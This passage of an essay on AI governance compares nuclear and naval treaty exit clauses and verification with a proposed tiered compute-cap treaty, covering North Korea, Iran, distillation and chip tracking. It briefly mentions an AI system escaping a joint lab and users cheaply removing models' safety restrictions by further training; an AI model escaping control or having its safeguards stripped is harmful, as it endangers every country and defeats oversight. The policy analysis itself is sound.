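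Iraq, Libya and Syria went much further. Iraq, then at war with Iran, expanded its secret program after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Libya bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from Khan's network, then gave up the program in December 2003. Syria was building an undeclared reactor when Israel destroyed it in September 2007, and in 2011 the IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council.

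Anger about slow disarmament does not explain these cases well. Libya began buying from Khan in the late 1990s, and Syria probably began its reactor a few years later, while the United States and Russia were making large cuts to their arsenals. If anger had been the main motive, those cuts should have made violations less attractive. None of the three belonged to the coalition that led the disarmament campaign in 2000. All three were enemies of Israel, which had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty. Like France and Italy in the 1920s, they seem to have worried more about a nearby rival than about the countries at the top of the hierarchy.

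Three cases are too few to rule out resentment as a secondary motive, and rulers with secret weapons programs rarely explain them honestly. Resentment may also have made violation easier to justify at home. But many countries share the grievance over Article VI, and very few have tried to build a bomb, so the grievance alone isn't enough to cause violation.

### Does disarmament encourage restraint?

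Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, examines the claim that disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states makes other states more willing to support non-proliferation. He sorts the arguments by whether they rely on security, institutions, norms, domestic politics or psychology. These mechanisms can operate separately. For example, a government that feels safe might still struggle to persuade its parliament to accept tougher inspections while the five ignore their own promise to disarm.

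A summary from the Belfer Center at Harvard sets out two objections. The first is that disarmament makes no difference because other factors drive proliferation. Critics point out that the United States and Russia made deep cuts to their arsenals without any noticeable rise in support for non-proliferation. The second is that disarmament could backfire if allies lost confidence in American protection and built their own weapons.

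The second objection has some support. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), introducing a collection of studies on nuclear policy, report that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build a bomb. But a guarantee depends on more than the number of warheads behind it. The United States has cut its arsenal deeply since the Cold War, and no country under its nuclear protection has built a bomb in that time.

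Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament tend, on balance, to increase support for non-proliferation, but will not solve the treaty's problems alone. Such support includes backing sanctions or accepting stricter inspections, and it is easier to believe that disarmament encourages this than that it would have changed Saddam Hussein's mind. The critics' evidence about past cuts is also less damaging than it looks, because governments judge the five nuclear-weapon states by their promises as well as their actions. Large cuts may earn these states little credit if they abandon the steps they agreed to in 2000.

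Grievance could still contribute to violations indirectly. A state that seeks a bomb risks sanctions or isolation if caught, but those penalties depend on the cooperation of many countries that have no quarrel with it. If resentment makes those countries reluctant to cooperate, cheating becomes safer. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, gave a similar warning after the 2026 conference, saying the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that others would keep their obligations regardless.

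Ford objects that governments use Article VI to excuse countries that break the rules. Some surely do, but Chatham House warns against treating the grievance as a bluff, because the sense of injustice is real enough to create political momentum that could damage the treaty. An excuse based on Article VI persuades other governments only because many of them think the grievance is fair, so serious disarmament talks would make the excuse less useful to a cheat.

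## What happened when North Korea left, and how should exit clauses be written?

Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea all broke the NPT in secret while they were members. North Korea is the only state that has ever announced it was leaving. Its exit showed that three months' notice does little good once a state has most of what it needs for a bomb.

### The first notice

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010). It should have had an inspection agreement in force within 18 months, but it didn't sign one until 30 January 1992 (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, *DPRK Announces NPT Withdrawal*). A small reactor at Yongbyon, which makes plutonium as it runs, had started up in 1986. So for about six years, a treaty member ran a reactor well suited to bomb-making without inspectors.

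When the inspectors arrived, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. IAEA chemists could check this because plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. Samples from Yongbyon indicated at least three separations between 1989 and 1991. The chemists couldn't tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. American intelligence thought there might be enough for one or two bombs.

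In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded access to two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from this work. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) report that it objected to a military exercise it considered threatening and said the inspectors lacked objectivity. With the second objection, North Korea used the investigation of its own breach as a ground for leaving.

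The Nuclear Threat Initiative records that on 1 April the board found North Korea was not complying with its inspection agreement. The board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which could have ordered North Korea to restore the situation that existed before the breach. But according to the Acronym Institute, China would not agree to action, so the Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors, and North Korea declined. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal notice one day before it would have taken effect.

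Park's *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that people who call this case a failure of the NPT overlook that inspectors exposed the violation and provided the evidence that made UN action and American diplomacy possible. This is a fair defense of the inspectors, but detection only helps if other governments then act, and the treaty leaves that to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

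### One day left

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium separation plant. About 8,000 used fuel rods, holding perhaps 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, stayed in storage under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two power reactors, and for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

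The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The accusation proved correct, according to Asia Business Daily's *Today Marks 20 Years Since North Korea's NPT Withdrawal*. That December the United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments. North Korea then announced that it was restarting its plants, removed the IAEA's cameras and seals, and expelled the three inspectors.

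On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect "automatically and immediately" the next day, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*. It reasoned that it had used all but one day of its notice period in 1993 and had only paused the countdown.

This reasoning is weak. Article X requires a notice to state the events that justify leaving. In 2003 North Korea cited new ones, hostile American policy and a recent IAEA resolution, so it should have given a new notice. Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that the drafters wanted three months so that the Security Council could deal with any exit that threatened peace. Letting a state pause its notice for ten years and then restart it defeats that purpose.

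But even a full three months' notice would probably have changed little. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Council again in February 2003. The Council met on 9 April, the day before that notice would have expired, expressed concern and took no action. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. It also demanded then that North Korea retract its withdrawal, but by that time North Korea had a bomb to bargain with.

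Nobody has settled whether North Korea is still a member of the NPT. The most common view, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is that it left on 10 April 2003, but the treaty's depositaries (the United States, Britain and Russia, which keep its official records) have issued no statement confirming this. Finke notes that the United Nations does not accept the withdrawal as legitimate and that the United States considers North Korea in violation. Chairs of NPT meetings have avoided the question by having officials hold the country's nameplate, and the usual count of 191 members includes North Korea.

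If North Korea never legally left the NPT, every one of its nuclear tests broke Article II, but if it left in April 2003, only its earlier conduct was a breach. The sanctions are valid in both cases because the Security Council can bind any UN member.

### Gathering the means, then leaving

Article X lets a party leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. The departing state makes this judgment itself. It has to give reasons, but no one else has to accept them.

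A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection. A government could therefore build the plants, collect the material, give notice, and start making weapons three months later without breaking the treaty. North Korea is an imperfect example because it cheated long before it left. No state has yet followed this route entirely lawfully. If one did, other states would find it harder to respond because they couldn't accuse it of a violation.

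The most prominent attempt at a repair is Security Council Resolution 1887, which the Council adopted unanimously in September 2009. It contains four relevant measures:

- The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay.
- It affirmed that a state which leaves remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member.
- It encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer leaves its inspection agreement or breaks it.
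- It urged exporters to require that inspection of those goods continue after an exit.

The rule on liability mostly restates general treaty law, and it would not affect a state that had complied until it withdrew. A right to reclaim supplied goods helps only when there is a supplier to exercise it. North Korea built its Yongbyon reactor itself from published British designs, and Iran's enrichment program began with equipment from the Khan network. A state planning to leave also has good reason to avoid suppliers who might want their goods back.

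Continued inspection is the most useful of the four, because an ordinary NPT inspection agreement ends when a state leaves the treaty, just when other governments most want information. But the resolution leaves it to each exporter to require continued inspection in its contracts. The promise to act without delay depends on relations among the Security Council's five veto-holding members.

NPT members have not agreed on their own collective response to withdrawal. Stricter exit rules would bind the lower tier more tightly while the five nuclear-weapon states have not yet met their disarmament obligations. A lower-tier state that does not want a bomb has few sources of leverage, and the right to leave is one of them.

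### Iran's withdrawal bills

Iran may be the next test. Inspectors have had no access to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and they cannot verify Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Before the bombing, the IAEA put that stock at about 440 kilograms, which by its yardstick is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

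Further American and Israeli attacks in 2026, and the assassination of Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, have strengthened calls to leave the treaty. On 9 September the IAEA voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (刁 and 沙达提, *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, 2026). Eleven days later, Iran's state-run Press TV reported that lawmakers had submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board (*Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of possible withdrawal an "unavoidable necessity".

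Parliament's bills matter less than they seem to. Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026) explains that the National Security Council would decide and the supreme leader would have the final say. In early November the council's head, Mohsen Rezaei, said Iran had not decided whether to change its nuclear doctrine. On 23 November the head of a parliamentary commission said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting the leadership's decision, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

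Iran's foreign ministry still says the country is committed to the NPT. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), reprinted from Al Jazeera, quotes the analyst Ali Vaez, who thinks Iran is staying in the treaty while keeping the option to leave. Iran allows inspections at its Bushehr power plant, which keeps diplomacy going, but not at the underground sites that matter most.

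This position has advantages over leaving. Iran already keeps inspectors away from the bombed sites, so a formal exit would give it little more freedom there, and it would give up a threat that may still win concessions. Iran is also under less pressure to decide quickly, since Euronews judges that the American midterm elections have made another full-scale attack less likely for now.

If Iran gave notice of withdrawal, its legal case would be much stronger than North Korea's. Two countries have bombed its nuclear facilities, and it is hard to think of an extraordinary event more closely related to the subject of the treaty. Law professor Daniel Joyner points out in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (European Society of International Law) that leaving would put Iran on the same legal footing as Israel, India and Pakistan. The notice would give other governments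 much less warning than the treaty's drafters intended, because nobody outside Iran has been able to measure Iran's uranium since June 2025.

### Other ways to write an exit

The naval treaties dealt with the same problem quite differently.

| Clause | Who may use it | Notice | Effect on other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article X | A party that decides extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests | 3 months | They stay bound |
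| Nuclear ban treaty, Article 17 | As in the NPT, but a state at war stays bound until the war ends | 12 months | They stay bound |
| Washington, Article XXIII | Any party, with no reason needed, to end the treaty from 31 December 1936 | 2 years | The treaty ends for all |
| Washington, Article XXII | A party in a war that affects its naval defense | No set period | They consult, and may also suspend if they can't agree |
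| London, Article 21 | A party whose security an outsider's shipbuilding affects | No set period | They may build more in proportion |

Under Article XXIII of the Washington treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, notice from one party ended the treaty for all five, and they had to meet within a year to discuss what came next. A country that wanted to build more battleships therefore had to accept that its rivals could do so too. This should deter a government that expects to lose the resulting arms race, but it did not deter Japan, where officers who rejected the naval ratio had taken control of the navy.

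A rule that one member's exit ends the treaty for everyone suits a small group of rivals. It would be disastrous in the NPT, where any one of 191 members could free all the others by leaving. Article X releases only the state that leaves, so South Korea and Japan were still bound after North Korea announced its exit, and neither has built a bomb.

The Washington treaty also gave parties options short of ending it. Under Article XXI, a party that thought changed circumstances had affected its security could call a conference to reconsider the terms, although any amendment needed everyone's agreement. Article XXII let a party suspend most of its obligations during a war. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty instead keeps a state bound until the war ends. The naval drafters probably assumed that no country would obey tonnage limits while fighting for survival. But a state losing a war is also the one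 most tempted to build a nuclear weapon, which is a good argument for the ban treaty's rule if such a state would obey it.

The London treaty's escalator clause, Article 21 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let a party exceed its limit if it felt threatened by an outsider's new ships. The party had to tell the others how much it wanted to exceed the limit, in which class of ship, and why, but it did not need their permission, and the treaty stayed in force. A party could not use the clause to respond to ships that the treaty allowed another member.

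Different parts of the London treaty also had different lifetimes. The tonnage limits expired at the end of 1936, with a conference due in 1935 to negotiate their replacement. The rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships had no end date. Governments could do the same for AI by letting a compute cap expire while keeping the duty to report large training runs.

### Finke's exit clause for AI

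Lennart Finke's July 2026 paper on AI agreements describes a treaty with an initial period of five years, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke bases the four-month wait on construction times. In the scenario, a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data center for them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has found that the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. If a member gives notice on the day the outsider starts building, the member is free of the cap four months later, just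 as the outsider's site opens.

So in this argument, the outsider's construction time limits how long the notice period can be. If B is the construction time and D is the delay before anyone detects the work, a member can respond in time only if its notice period is no longer than B − D. With a one-month delay, the longest safe notice period is three months for a four-month build and 11 months for a 12-month build. Finke's figure is based on a cautious estimate of how fast the outsider can build, but it includes no delay in detection.

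The paper's summaries of older treaties contain some errors. Its appendix gives the NPT's withdrawal notice as six months instead of three, so a reader could wrongly think that four months is shorter than the nuclear precedent. For the Washington treaty, it gives a minimum term of about 14 years but then puts Japan's notice at the end of a "24-year period". In fact, Japan gave notice less than 13 years after signing, and the treaty was in force for a little over 13 years.

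These slips don't affect the four-month figure, which comes from building times. Finke also cites the Washington naval treaty's relative success as one reason to leave out the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider could realistically catch up. But that treaty let any party end it for everyone and let a party at war suspend it, so its success isn't evidence that a treaty with no exit would work.

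The larger problem is that a notice period has two conflicting purposes. A member that fears an outsider wants a short notice period so that it can respond quickly, while the members it would leave behind want a long one so that they can prepare for what it might do. Finke's calculation covers only the first purpose. North Korea's exit involved the second, and even three months was too short for the other members to prepare.

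### What could a state build during its notice?

The treaty texts and the North Korean case allow a rough comparison. The Washington treaty let a navy start building a new battleship three years before the old one was due for replacement, which implies a three-year build. North Korean officials told Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist who visited Yongbyon in January 2004, that they had separated the plutonium from all 8,000 fuel rods between mid-January and the end of June 2003. That is about 5 kilograms of plutonium a month, and the Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms. The table assumes that work starts on the day of notice.

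| Notice | Battleship | Plutonium at the 2003 rate | Fastest data center | Gigawatt data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (North Korea's claim) | Almost none | 0.2 kg | 1% built | Under 1% built |
| 3 months (NPT) | 8% built | 15 kg, two bombs | 75% built | 25% built |
| 4 months (Finke) | 11% built | 20 kg, three bombs | One | 33% built |
| 12 months (nuclear ban treaty) | 33% built | All 25–30 kg, four or five bombs | Three in succession | One |
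| 24 months (Washington) | 67% built | The same, plus any from new fuel | Six in succession | Two in succession |

The data-center columns are for a state that already has the chips and builds one site at a time. A richer state could build several at once. The plutonium column covers only the metal, and a state would still need to make and assemble the rest of each weapon.

The law also treats these activities differently. A navy could not begin a new battleship beyond its limit until the treaty had ended, so the other powers had the notice period plus the whole construction time as warning, or about five years in principle. Japan finished its first *Yamato*-class battleship in December 1941, seven years after giving notice.

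Under the nuclear treaty, a state can do much of the work toward a weapon before it gives notice of withdrawal, so other states may have little more than the three-month notice period as warning. An AI treaty that limited training but not hardware would have the same problem. A state could build its data centers while complying with the treaty, train a model to just below the cap, and continue training it on the day its notice period ended.

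How quickly the state then moved beyond the cap would depend on how high the cap was. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. Starting from the cap, it would reach twice the permitted total in about seven hours if the cap were 10^24 FLOP, and in more than nine months if it were 10^27.

A low cap therefore needs limits on hardware as well. Scher and colleagues propose keeping all but very small groups of chips in monitored facilities. If a state also had to wait until its notice expired before building an unmonitored site, the other parties would have at least four more months of warning, based on today's fastest construction. This would fail if the state could expel the monitors and use an existing site, as North Korea did at Yongbyon.

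### Writing an exit for a tiered regime

Drafters can ease the conflict over notice periods by writing separate clauses for the two dangers. One clause could require a member that wants to leave to give at least a year's notice. Another, an escalator clause like London's, could let a member that fears an outsider exceed the cap quickly without leaving.

The London version would need tighter limits, because it let the threatened country decide how much to build and then let the others follow. Under a compute cap, each increase could add to the danger the treaty exists to prevent. An inspection body could first confirm that the outsider's data center exists. The treaty could then limit any increase to the size of that site, and withdraw the increase if the outsider stops.

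A regime with a joint lab could also respond by having the lab protect members from the outsider. The lab already works above the cap, so it could use its own systems to do this while everyone else's cap stayed where it was. Lower-tier states would then depend on the lab much as American allies depend on American nuclear weapons, and some might not trust it to act for them.

North Korea's exit also suggests a few simple rules. If a state suspends its notice of withdrawal, the notice should lapse, so that the state has to start again if it later decides to leave. Inspections should continue during the notice period and for a fixed time afterwards, under an agreement that does not depend on membership. The other parties should also decide in advance how they will respond to a notice, such as by immediately halting chip exports, because a council with vetoes may do nothing. A reactor can run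 for decades, but Belfield points out that chips go out of date within a few years, so the threat of an export halt is stronger for AI. A halt would still be too slow to stop a state that needed only a few months of training.

The fixed term is harder to design. A five-year term gives a dissatisfied state a reason to wait instead of leaving, but Finke admits that developers who expect the treaty to lapse will spend the end of the term preparing to race. If renewal needs everyone's consent, any party can also end the treaty at year five by refusing, without citing an extraordinary event or giving notice. Finke suggests that the agreement of a subset of parties might be enough. The NPT had a similar rule in 1995, when a majority of its parties could extend the treaty for all of them.

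Each of these rules makes leaving harder, which gives lower-tier states a reason not to join. A long notice period would keep such a state in the lower tier for another year or more after it had concluded that the treaty was unsafe. The state could fairly ask for something in return, such as a guaranteed review of the cap or a vote on renewal that upper-tier states cannot veto.

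## Where do the nuclear and naval precedents fail to fit frontier AI?

Anyone who borrows an exit clause or inspection rule from the nuclear and naval treaties assumes that AI resembles bombs or battleships in whatever respect made the rule work. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI differs too much from nuclear technology for such borrowing. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold so completely. A state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

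Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. For AI they prefer bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely available technology.

Their point about gradual value weakens the comparison with the NPT much more than the one with the Washington naval treaty. That treaty rationed aircraft carriers, which they name as a technology whose value is gradual. A navy with 60 percent of its rival's tonnage still had a useful fleet, just as a country whose best models are a year behind the frontier still has useful AI. On this argument, tiers set by ratio, as in the naval treaty, would suit AI better than tiers set by status, as in the NPT.

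Hatz finds the nuclear comparison useful for more than its warnings. It gives researchers terms for discussing deterrence and stability, and evidence that governments have seriously considered radical ideas. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. That makes it a closer match for a joint AI lab than the NPT is, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

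This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't help a drafter who wants to copy a particular clause.

### What a treaty can count

The naval treaties limited tons of warship, and nuclear inspectors measure kilograms of plutonium. A compute cap limits computing operations, but AI capability also depends on algorithms and data, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. Battleships of 35,000 tons also improved between 1922 and 1936, but far more slowly than AI models do. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run. Daley therefore treats a large training run as a warning sign rather than a measure of capability.

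The usual reply is that governments can count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors. Only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. With so few factories, governments could use a treaty to track each new chip from production to a monitored data center, or to halt production altogether.

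Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers already get advanced chips into China, and that Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the concentration to last for the next few years, while Ansari warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the opportunity is shrinking. A five-year treaty could probably rely on chip controls, but a permanent one could not.

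### Copying

A trained AI model can be copied, whereas a navy that wanted another battleship had to build it. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals the file has the model. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it. Many developers publish their weights, so anyone can download those models without stealing them. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that users can cheaply remove a model's safety restrictions by training it a little further.

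Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 documents, gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

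On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since late 2024, partly through intermediaries that get around American companies' regional restrictions. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

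China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It called distillation a normal technique and said American companies distill Chinese models extensively. It also accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power, offered talks, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported that four of the named companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

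The ministry's denial is hard to believe. An earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, also denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, but called the practice widespread in both countries. Chinese researchers have described doing it in published papers. Just Security reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

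The ministry has a stronger case on the law. Distillation isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. The American advisory also contains at least one doubtful detail. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies which distill American models "can never get ahead of us". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House official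 Michael Kratsios similarly doubts that the abilities of distilled models will hold up over time.

Bessent's argument is more reassuring for a commercial race than for a tiered treaty. The treaty is meant to keep dangerous abilities inside one lab, and a copy that arrives a year late may still be dangerous.

A compute cap would do little to prevent this copying. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the Shanghai examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, one pass through them with a 72-billion-weight model like Alibaba's would take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Even training on ten billion tokens would take only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, below the 10^22 at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. But the student model must already be capable, and a low cap would limit how capable it could be.

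Distillation also makes it harder to compensate the lower tier. MacAskill and Belfield both propose giving countries outside the joint lab access to some of its models, but any answer those models give could be used to train another model. The lab could withhold its best models, but then it would have less to offer. The American agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. A joint lab that did this to treaty members would be secretly breaking its promise of access.

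### Companies instead of navies

Private shipyards built many 1920s warships for navies, whereas AI developers sell to the public. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Limits on battleships saved governments money, but a compute cap would cost companies revenue, even in upper-tier countries. MacAskill's plan, for example, would stop American companies from training frontier models on their own. Those companies could campaign against the treaty at home, as Japan's naval officers did against the naval limits.

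Private ownership of frontier AI makes a treaty harder to pass and keep, but not much harder to write, because treaties often bind companies through their governments. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and the IAEA inspects privately owned nuclear power plants. Some features of the AI industry would even help inspectors. For example, Ansari notes that cloud companies already record, for billing, which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power the chips draw.

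### What the lower tier gives up

A country that renounced nuclear weapons could still build nuclear power stations. Klyman and Piliero argue that this was possible because a power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor separated plutonium. The distinction is less sharp than they suggest, since Japan separates plutonium for use as fuel, but AI has no comparable distinction. A system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A state that accepts a compute cap therefore limits something its hospitals, banks and factories may want.

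The lower tier also gives up more over time if the cap stays fixed, whereas Japan's treaty ratio of 60 percent in battleships never got worse. Ansari estimates that frontier training compute has historically doubled about every six months. Suppose a joint lab kept up that pace, and everyone else's cap was also set at 60 percent of the lab's initial compute. After five years, the lower tier would have about 0.06 percent of the lab's compute.

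The cap has the advantage of restricting only how countries train models, not how they use them. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that freely available models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most business and military purposes. They use this to argue against non-proliferation, because controlling the frontier would then achieve little, but it also implies that states below the cap would lose little. The more frontier models add, the more those states give up. A tiered treaty is easiest to justify if models above the cap are much more dangerous than those below it but only slightly more useful, and nobody knows whether that will be true.

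### What the upper tier gains

The five nuclear-weapon states deter one another, but a lab with a monopoly on frontier AI would have no equal to deter it. If its systems sped up its research, its lead might grow until nobody could catch up.

Daley sees this as a limit on how far arms control can guide AI policy. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and on each side's ability to destroy the other. A country that expects a lasting monopoly has little reason to accept even monitoring, since monitoring could warn its rival and weaken its advantage. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, similarly argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that the Baruch Plan failed because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve American dominance.

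A lasting monopoly isn't certain. In June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn called superintelligence an unproven idea, though they accepted it could give its creator a permanent advantage. Copying also makes a monopoly harder to keep. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that a secret AI project would also leak its main ideas, leaving its rivals close behind.

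Some researchers would try to recreate mutual vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers deter a bid for dominance by threatening to attack the data centers behind it. This depends on a rival noticing the bid in time, and a mistaken attack could start a war. MacAskill's kill switches are a milder safeguard, because they let the project's founding countries restrain one another. They would not protect a country outside the project, such as a rival great power asked to accept second place.

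### Danger inside the joint lab

MAGIC's critics point out that an AI system that escaped from the joint lab could harm every country, so restraint in the lower tier can't remove the whole danger. By contrast, when the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* blew up at anchor in 1943, the explosion killed more than 1,100 people on board but endangered no other country.

Having a single lab develop frontier AI may still remove most of the risk of catastrophe. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Replacing them with one equally careful lab would cut the risk to 5 percent, and a lab with no competitors could be more careful.

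This calculation's weak point is its assumption that the developers' risks are independent. If the danger comes from something that nobody understands about controlling advanced AI, all ten developers would probably make the same mistake. The total risk with ten developers would then be much closer to 5 percent, and a single lab would reduce it much less. A joint lab might even increase the risk if, as in MacAskill's plan, it paid for larger training runs than any company would attempt.

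Every country would therefore have a direct interest in how the lab is run. Non-nuclear states want the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm, but the NPT gives them no say in how the five handle their weapons. A lower-tier state in an AI treaty could reasonably ask for more, such as a vote on when the lab must stop.

### What can inspectors verify now?

Governments could already verify how many AI chips a declared data center holds if they let inspectors in, but they can't yet verify from a distance what the chips are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that inspectors could start visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most of the more technical methods need years of research.

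Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and similarly concludes that the ones a treaty would most need are the least developed: chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and limits built into the hardware. Chips that count their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so a treaty could not rely on them for about five and a half to eight years. Software can already recognize AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

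Undeclared data centers are a harder problem. Chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors can't detect them the way they detect uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centers for only 15 percent of the total. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

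How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on detection with the time a site would need to reach each of three proposed caps. The times are based on each chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 40 percent of its top speed.

| Hidden site | How visible is it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
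| 100 H100 chips | Fits in a 12-meter container | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Has cooling like a hospital's or hotel's | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Satellites can usually find it unless someone disguises it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A high cap is much easier to verify than a low one. To break a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a cheat would need a site so large that others would probably notice it. At 10^24, a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building would be enough. But a high cap permits more capable models. Scher and Thiergart add that a cheat could split one training run across several small sites, which is one reason they would track chips instead of searching for buildings.

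The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also borrows from older agreements. Each party would use its own satellites and other remote sensors and promise not to interfere with the other's, as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Inspections on demand would be modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Better technology may not settle how much inspection is enough. Daley cites the 1963 negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than figures derived from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

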